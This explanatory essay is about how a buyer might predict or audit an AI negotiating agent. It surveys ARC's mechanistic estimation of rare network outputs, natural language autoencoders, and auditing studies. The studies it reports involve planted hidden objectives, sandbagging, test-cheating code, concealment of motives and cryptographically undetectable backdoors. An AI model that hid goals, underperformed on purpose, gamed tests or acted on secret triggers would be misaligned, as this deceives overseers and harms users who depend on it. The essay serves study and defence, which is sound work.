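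The guarantee also needs an accurate estimate of the overall rate, because an underestimate would make the agent look safer than it is. Wu and Hilton suggest using a broad distribution to look for models that behave well in training but cause a catastrophe in use. The later section on interpretability covers the case of deliberately hidden triggers. They add that the definition of a catastrophe must be strict enough that the model can't meet it by accident, because a broad distribution includes many strange inputs that could cause harmless mistakes.

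## Calculating average behaviour from the weights without running them

All the estimates in the last section began by running the counterpart. ARC wants an algorithm that reads a network's weights and calculates how often the network will fail, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. So far this works for some networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models.

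An example from ARC shows how much there is to gain. Suppose a failure happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each of them holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the failure rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single failure. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total, but multiplying their rates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together and the true failure rate is one in a billion, the estimate is a billion times too low. The 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal this, so the evidence for independence has to come from the weights.

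### The matching sampling principle

Averaging N sampled runs of a network estimates its average output with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output over the network's inputs. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network.

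The full statement splits what the network M receives into a context c and an input x. For a seller's agent, c could be the product on sale and x the rest of the buyer's message. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every set of weights θ an explanation π that is at most about as long as the weights, such that for every error tolerance ε:

1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
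2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of 1/ε² samples:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating. Without it, π could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe how the network works. Only an algorithm needs to use the explanation, so it doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects some explanations to be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

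The third condition still has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen inputs behave like seen ones, either in the whole network or in any part of it. If two nodes rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't treat them as correlated in general. It may choose at random which inputs to check, but it can use each result only for the input checked.

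ARC thinks this method can compete with sampling because a large gap between a rough estimate and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation predicts a 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap of this size can't be due to chance. Parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits and therefore be correlated, in which case the explanation can include the correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then specify the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give a 1, which is slightly better than taking 512 samples. Because of cases like this, ARC expects only to match sampling in general, but it hopes to do much better on trained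 networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### One node

A single ReLU node is enough to show how calculation can beat sampling. Let its input x follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Negative inputs give an output of zero, so the average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

This is exact, whereas averaging N runs gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.341/N), because the output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. A standard error of 0.01 takes about 3,400 runs, and 0.001 takes about 340,000.

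If the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, the average output is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. A similar formula gives the variance.

### From one layer to the next

In a larger network, only the first layer is certain to receive sums that follow a bell curve. Take a tiny network with two independent standard Gaussian inputs. Its first layer computes

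h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

and its second layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The sums inside the first two ReLUs are both standard Gaussians, so h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Because they share x₁, they also have a covariance, which works out at 0.180. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of

0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322

If this difference followed a bell curve, the final output would average 0.227. The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is 27% too high. The difference doesn't follow a bell curve because it is exactly zero 35% of the time, when both nodes output zero.

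Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, including how it departs from a bell curve. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and fourth-order ones mostly measure how heavy the tails are. For a quantity X with mean m, the fourth-order cumulant is

κ₄ = E[(X − m)⁴] − 3 · (E[(X − m)²])²

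All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a bell curve. The fourth cumulant of h₁ − h₂, κ₄, is about 0.22, and including it lowers the estimate from 0.227 to 0.206, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the same idea to whole networks, using an algorithm called cumulant propagation. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and updates them layer by layer, in two steps per layer, until it reaches the output. It does this without running the network on any input.

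The first step covers the weighted sums, and it is exact as long as the cumulants going in are. If W is the layer's table of weights, μ the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, the new values are

μ → Wμ and Σ → WΣWᵀ

Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, fourth-order ones need four, and so on.

The second step covers the ReLUs, which are harder because they aren't linear. The algorithm rewrites ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which have convenient averages under a bell curve. For a standard Gaussian z,

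ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Every term after the first averages zero, which leaves the 0.399 found above. The other coefficients determine how cumulants change. If two sums are standard Gaussians with correlation r, then after the ReLUs their covariance is

0.25r + 0.0796r² + 0.0066r⁴ + …

In the tiny network r is 0.6, and the first three terms give 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 = 0.180.

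In a random network with n nodes per layer, the correlation between two different nodes is typically around 1/√n. With 256 nodes that is 1/16, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second only 0.0003. The algorithm can drop the later terms with little error, and that error shrinks as the network gets wider. This doesn't work for a node's own variance, where r is 1, because the first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, however wide the network is. The algorithm handles repeated nodes separately, for instance by calculating each variance with the exact one-node formula. When ARC removed this and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

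Someone using the algorithm has to choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K:

| K | What the highest order describes | Numbers of that order per layer, width 256 | Squared error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single nodes | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | Pairs of nodes | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | Sets of three | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Sets of four | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

Many of these numbers are duplicates, since the covariance of nodes 1 and 2 is the same as that of nodes 2 and 1. When K is 3 or more, a factorised version of the algorithm stores the highest order more compactly. For wide networks, this cuts the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

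### What the theorem covers

ARC's theorem is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every node in one layer feeds every node in the next. The weights are random draws from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussians. One run takes on the order of n² multiplications, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². ARC proves that the factorised version of cumulant propagation needs only

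n/ε²

which is n times faster, up to a constant factor. The case K = 2 shows where the saving comes from. Updating the covariances costs about as much as n runs, and the squared error is then on the order of 1/n². Sampling would need on the order of n² runs to match that.

The theorem applies only if the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and the function in each node is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, although ARC believes the proof can be extended. The target for the squared error must also be on the order of 1/n² or smaller, but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For looser targets, ARC proves only that the basic version matches sampling. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

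### Results at width 256

ARC tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion sampled runs of each network as the reference. With 256 nodes per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the factorised versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

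Sampling has the same accuracy at any depth, while cumulant propagation adds some error at every layer. ARC conjectures that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. The measured errors roughly followed this pattern in deep networks. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders sometimes made the estimate worse. This gives a user one warning sign: if the estimates for K = 2, 3 and 4 don't settle down, none of them deserves much trust.

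The factors above are based on counts of arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

### Estimating rare outputs

The most encouraging result for predicting a counterpart concerns rare outputs. ARC replaced the last ReLU in its four-layer networks with a test that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The calculation, with K = 3, took about as much compute as 5,695 runs.

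With that many runs, sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The calculation had a typical relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed all the alternatives ARC tried until the probabilities fell to about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling's limit.

Like activation extrapolation, this works without an example of the rare output. But the calculated distribution must be right far from the average, where a small missing cumulant matters most. A user can check the calculation for common outputs against a few thousand runs. A clear disagreement would show that something is wrong, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that the tail is right.

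### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve on these methods, mainly for deeper networks. Each contestant's program received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each node. AIcrowd ranked programs by a score, which was the squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. Using less than a minimum share did not reduce the score further. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

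The networks changed from round to round, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describe:

| Round | Nodes per layer | Layers | Layers divided by width | Budget, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about 65,000 |
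| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 65,000 |

Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64 lowers the bound on the squared error 64-fold at K = 2.

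*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a forum survey of participants' write-ups, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. An updated version of the survey (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares a simple calculation with plain sampling using equal compute. At a width of 64, sampling overtook the calculation before 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, the calculation remained competitive to about 48 layers or more. On networks like those of Phase 1, the two methods performed almost equally.

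But that comparison used only about 512 sampling runs, and the contest's budget allowed 65,000. Sampling can keep reducing its error by using all of them. The calculation couldn't make good use of the remaining budget, because moving to higher orders barely helped at this depth.

Most of the strong published entries used clever sampling. Several teams replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 carefully spread directions, arranged in opposite pairs. Others combined sampling with calculation. One did a quick calculation to sort nodes into those that almost always output zero, those that almost never do, and the uncertain ones, then used its samples on the uncertain ones.

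Another mixed method, the control variate, uses calculation to correct for unlucky samples. Let X̄ be the sampled average of the output, Ȳ the sampled average of some node in a middle layer, and m that node's calculated average. The corrected estimate is

X̄ − β(Ȳ − m)

If the middle node's average is 0.02 too high in the samples, and the output usually changes by half as much as that node, then β is 0.5 and the method subtracts 0.01 from the output estimate. When m is exact and the two averages have correlation ρ, the best β leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36%. Nodes near the output correlate with it more strongly, but m is less accurate there because the calculation has passed through more layers. One team that corrected at layer 9 reduced its final error by 17.6%.

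Team Puffi also entered a purely mechanistic method, which kept a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of the third-order method. Its squared error was still about eight times that of the method using carefully spread directions.

The top entry's method is less clear. AIcrowd removed the two leading scores from the public table when it rescored Phase 1, and by mid-August the new leader had not published a method. AIcrowd bases the final ranking, which determines the prizes, on a private re-run with new networks rather than on the public tables. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but neither phase seems to have official final results yet.

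One Phase 2 write-up, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), suggests that the wider networks did help calculation. It takes 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling, and reports an error 24.85% below its baseline. This is close to what theory predicts for two independent errors. If the calculation has squared error a and sampling has 3a, the blend has

0.75² · a + 0.25² · 3a = 0.75a

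which is 25% lower than the calculation alone, and no other weights do better. The entry used about 9% of the budget, so it doesn't show which approach would win with all of it.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods for a separate prize, which goes to the entry that most improves ARC's understanding. A mechanistic method winning that prize wouldn't establish that calculation has caught up with sampling, because only the scores can show that.

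### Whether calculation can always win

Calculation can compete in cases other than random MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic methods for several other random problems, none of which has learned parameters. One example is estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfies a random list of logical conditions.

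ARC had also hoped to prove that a mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a small margin. After N runs, sampling's squared error is V/N, and adding this up over all values of N gives

V · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit. A method for which the total stays finite must be slightly better than sampling, by roughly a logarithmic factor. This property is purely formal, so AI systems could have searched for methods that have it without anyone first defining "mechanistic".

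About six months later, on 4 December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported a counterexample to this hope. An internal OpenAI model found it, and Hilton and colleagues checked it in Lean. The speedup is possible for some problems, but not all. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues still see it as slight evidence against the principle and ARC's programme as a whole.

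### From random networks to a real counterpart

The biggest difference between these networks and a seller's agent is that the agent has been trained. Cumulant propagation starts from bell curves and tracks the lowest-order departures from them. Higher-order departures are small enough to ignore in a random network, but ARC points out that a few specific ones can become much more important in a trained network.

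Suppose an agent overcharges only when four particular features appear together. Every pair and every set of three may look independent, so that only a fourth-order cumulant reveals the pattern. A layer of 256 nodes contains about 175 million sets of four, and language models are much wider. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice about which cumulants to track, and updating that advice at every step of training.

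This part of the programme is much less developed. ARC conceded in June 2026 that it didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. An experiment in its paper on wide random MLPs also hints at the difficulty. ARC trained a small network to imitate a random one by adjusting the small network's weights to reduce a calculated estimate of how much the two networks' outputs differed. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the small network's weights stopped being random as soon as training began.

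Language models are also transformers, not MLPs. In a transformer, each position in the text takes in information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text. The network therefore multiplies one calculated quantity by another and applies softmax inside its layers, so the ReLU formulas above aren't enough. ARC presents the extension to transformers as future work.

Even an accurate method for one run of a transformer would cover only the next token, and a negotiation takes thousands of tokens. The method would have to follow all the ways the conversation could go, or at least a good summary of them. It would also need a precise test for failure, which is as hard to write here as it is for a proof. If another language model judges failure instead, the method has to analyse that model too.

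Depth may be less of a problem than the contest suggests. Large language models usually have thousands of nodes per layer and about a hundred layers or fewer, so their ratio of depth to width is closer to that of Phase 2 than Phase 1. The comparison is rough because ARC's conjecture is about random MLPs.

The last gap is the input distribution. ARC's networks receive Gaussian inputs with a known formula, but nobody has a formula for the messages that buyers send, and a buyer has only examples of them. ARC allows its methods to learn about the inputs from samples, but not about the network. It reasons that training may have shaped the weights in a way that fools us, while naturally occurring inputs have not been shaped that way.

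The simplest approach is to fit a distribution to the examples and then calculate the average output from that distribution. Suppose the inputs to a single ReLU are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0. Running T examples and averaging the outputs gives an estimate with variance 0.341/T. Estimating the mean of the inputs first and then using the exact formula for the average output gives a modestly lower variance of about 0.25/T.

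The improvement is much larger for rare events. For example, the input exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000. A thousand examples will almost always contain no such case, so counting gives an estimate of zero. Estimating the mean from the same thousand examples and calculating the tail probability from it typically gives an answer within about 13% of the true value.

But this works only because the inputs follow a bell curve. If their tail is heavier, the calculated probability can be far too low, and a thousand examples may not reveal the error. Activation extrapolation had the same weakness with the values inside the network. ARC's reason for trusting the examples also doesn't apply to inputs that somebody chose deliberately, such as messages designed to make a seller's agent reveal its lowest price.

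## What interpretability can tell about a trained language model

Interpretability researchers look at the numbers inside a trained language model while it runs, guess what some of them represent, and use those guesses to decide what to test next. Nobody can yet calculate what such a model will do in the way that cumulant propagation calculates the average output of a random network. For someone who wants to predict a counterpart, interpretability is mainly useful today for choosing which few inputs to run when there are too many to run them all.

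Suppose a seller's agent overcharges only when the buyer mentions an upcoming audit, which happens in one order in 100,000. A tester who draws orders at random needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such order. But if the tester already suspects the trigger, they can write 20 orders that mention an audit, run each with and without the mention, and have good evidence after 40 runs of whether it causes the overcharging.

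### From an internal finding to a prediction

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The word "vodka", the obvious explanation in one conversation, probably did not cause the model to answer in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

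They then checked five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In every one, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight hints and to answer in it. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they later found such examples.

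A predictor without the training data could still have used the hypothesis by running the model on English prompts with and without hints of a foreign speaker and counting how often it switched languages. Those runs would be the evidence for the prediction, and the internal finding would only have helped the predictor choose which runs to do.

One observation can fit several hypotheses that predict different things. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It might have been hiding the tool's result on purpose, or it might have worked out the answer itself and relied on that.

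The descriptions supported the second explanation, because they mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer and not in the steps before. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also indicated that the model's own answer had more influence than the tool's. If the second explanation is right, the model should give the tool's answer when a sum is too long to do without one, whereas a model that habitually hides what its tools return should do so on long sums too. Running the model on a few harder sums would distinguish the two explanations, and a buyer has good reason to do this if the seller's agent looks up prices with a tool.

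### How a tool turns activations into text

For each token, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers at every layer. The usual way to interpret such a list, h, has been a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites it as a sum of learned patterns, or features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. To find out what a feature represents, a person or another model reads the texts in which it is strongest. A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features it learned, and it may not have learned one for the concept that matters.

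A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description instead. It works with copies of the model under study:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researcher records its activation h for one token at a chosen layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives h but not the text, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a guess at the original numbers, ĥ.
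4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to make ĥ closer to h.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so a description a few paragraphs long preserves most of the variation in the activations.

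A description can score highly without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced increasingly garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to write ordinary summaries. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly.

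Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false. One description of an activation quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Claims about a text's general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so they look for recurring themes and then try to confirm them by other means.

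One such check is to edit the description. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference, Δ, to the model's activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the change worked only about half the time.

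A more telling experiment used a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no number for the model to copy.

But the even answers depended on small details of the prompt and on rounding, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. So a correct explanation of one run may not predict what the same weights will do in a slightly different set-up.

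Cost is another limit. Most of the training of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, which is about $1,700 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. Using the NLA is also expensive, because it writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. At the earlier illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, describing every token of a 500,000-token task would cost $250, compared with 50 cents to run the task. A tester therefore has to choose which tokens to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published NLAs for several open models. These seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the same models too, although the researchers haven't studied this carefully. A buyer whose counterpart runs on one of those models could skip the training.

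The Jacobian lens is another way to read the middle layers. It estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate any activation into a list of related words. The translation is a single multiplication per layer. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve the lens by grouping similar activations, computing a separate average for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor translations. A list of words takes far less computation to produce than a description but shows less about how the concepts are connected.

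### Full accounts and partial tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Complete accounts have proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such translation, though the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

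One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tester who reads the reasoning in simulated runs will miss more. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, NLA descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

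*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar turn by Google DeepMind's team, from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical problems. Some researchers still pursue full accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. On this view, the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

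Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it would remove a large obstacle, but a predictor would still need to know how the neurons act together on a new input. ARC similarly argues that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking each neuron separately could miss deception that arises from neurons acting together.

### Audits with different kinds of access

Researchers measure how much internal access helps by training a model to have a hidden habit and asking investigators to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one of the best-known targets in 2025. Their model has learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further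 training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why it behaves this way. Investigators succeed if they discover the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four teams of people found the hidden objective. Later experiments replaced the people with AI agents, which could repeat the audit many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data and failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for those documents.

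Without the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without one found it in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. If the runs are independent, about 17 runs at a 13% success rate give a 90% chance of at least one correct report. The buyer would then have to test the competing explanations to find the correct one.

The researchers also had information that a buyer wouldn't have. Earlier work had located the relevant feature at a particular layer, so they put the NLA there. NLAs at a later layer produced text that referred to some of the model's biases but not to the idea of reward-model errors that connects them.

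Training data helped a lot when the agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost at once. An NLA added nothing in that condition. Agents with all the data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there.

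The NLA helped agents connect an odd habit they had already seen with its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Knowing the cause can still help with prediction, because an investigator who finds the Oxford list can predict dozens of habits without having seen them.

*AuditBench* covers more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 habits in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training set-ups for each, which gave 56 models. One habit is a bias towards Russia's interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. These are some of the results over all 56 models:

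| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internal values | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that someone else began | No | 51.6% |
| A push towards honesty, added to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. When the investigating agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, so the wide choice of runs mattered most. These methods don't use the model's internal values, but they require control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone who runs public weights has this control, but a customer who uses the model through a website usually doesn't.

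On the easiest models, the five tools that use internal values had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models that resisted questioning best, these tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. In the hardest set-up, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A buyer who doesn't know how a counterpart was trained can't tell which of these figures applies.

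In some cases, internal evidence helped the agent find a model's habit. One such habit was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. On one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box techniques in the table each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

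None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. Having that model write users' messages exposed the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic. This kind of habit should worry a buyer most, since an agent that treats one group differently looks normal to everyone else.

The agent often had evidence available but used it poorly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Pushing the models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model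 from 2025, would probably do better. But the models' habits came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that emerges gradually.

People also find such audits hard. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four researchers five models, two of which hid some of their ability in tests. The team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and probes (simple formulas that look for signs of deception in the activations). It classified one model correctly, suspecting all three honest models and missing one of the two that hid their ability. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

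Training was much better at removing the hidden underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of every underperforming model, but training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. If the weights of the seller's agent are public, a buyer can train a copy in the same way. The copy shows what the agent is able to do, but the agent the seller runs hasn't had the extra training and may behave differently.

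### Triggers that nobody can feasibly find

In all these experiments, a better investigator might have found the habit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some triggers cannot be found by any investigator with realistic computing power. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The bank can test the network on as many applications as it likes and see nothing wrong.

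The first result covers investigators who can only run the network, and it applies to any classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. Finding a trigger without the key is as hard as forging a digital signature, which websites use to prove their identity. Even someone who can run both the original network and the altered one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. An investigator who has seen examples of the trigger still can't make a new one.

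Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for two simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a network with a planted trigger from a clean one, even given the weights and the training data. Large language models are not among these networks, but *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a more general result about triggers that people with the weights cannot detect.

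Despite these theorems, the failure rate measured on ordinary orders is still right for ordinary orders if no feasible search can find an input where the altered network behaves differently. The danger is that someone with the key will use it. A buyer can't prevent this by being careful with its own messages, because the seller controls the system prompt, the documents and the tool results, any of which could contain the trigger. Limiting what the agent's output can do is safer. For instance, the public invoicing script described earlier prevents overcharging with or without a trigger.

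Obfuscation would also defeat interpretability. Two networks can give the same output on every input even though one has a recognisable group of nodes that checks for a customs code and then reveals the lowest price, while the other spreads the same calculation over thousands of nodes, none of which has a clear role. An analyst would normally learn much more from the first. But if the developer scrambles both with the indistinguishability obfuscation mentioned earlier, the analyst learns nothing from either network's weights beyond what running them would show.

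### Watching the training

ARC proposes observing training as well as the finished weights. A network's weights start out random, and training adds structure to them in small steps. An observer who records each new structure as it forms doesn't have to recover it later from the finished weights, where it may be hidden. ARC believes this monitoring is necessary for tests that a deceptive model can't fool.

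A training recipe can also be a much shorter description of a network than its weights. ARC's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used are enough in principle to reproduce the network. For a language model, the description would also have to include an enormous amount of text. ARC doesn't yet know how to turn such a description into a prediction.

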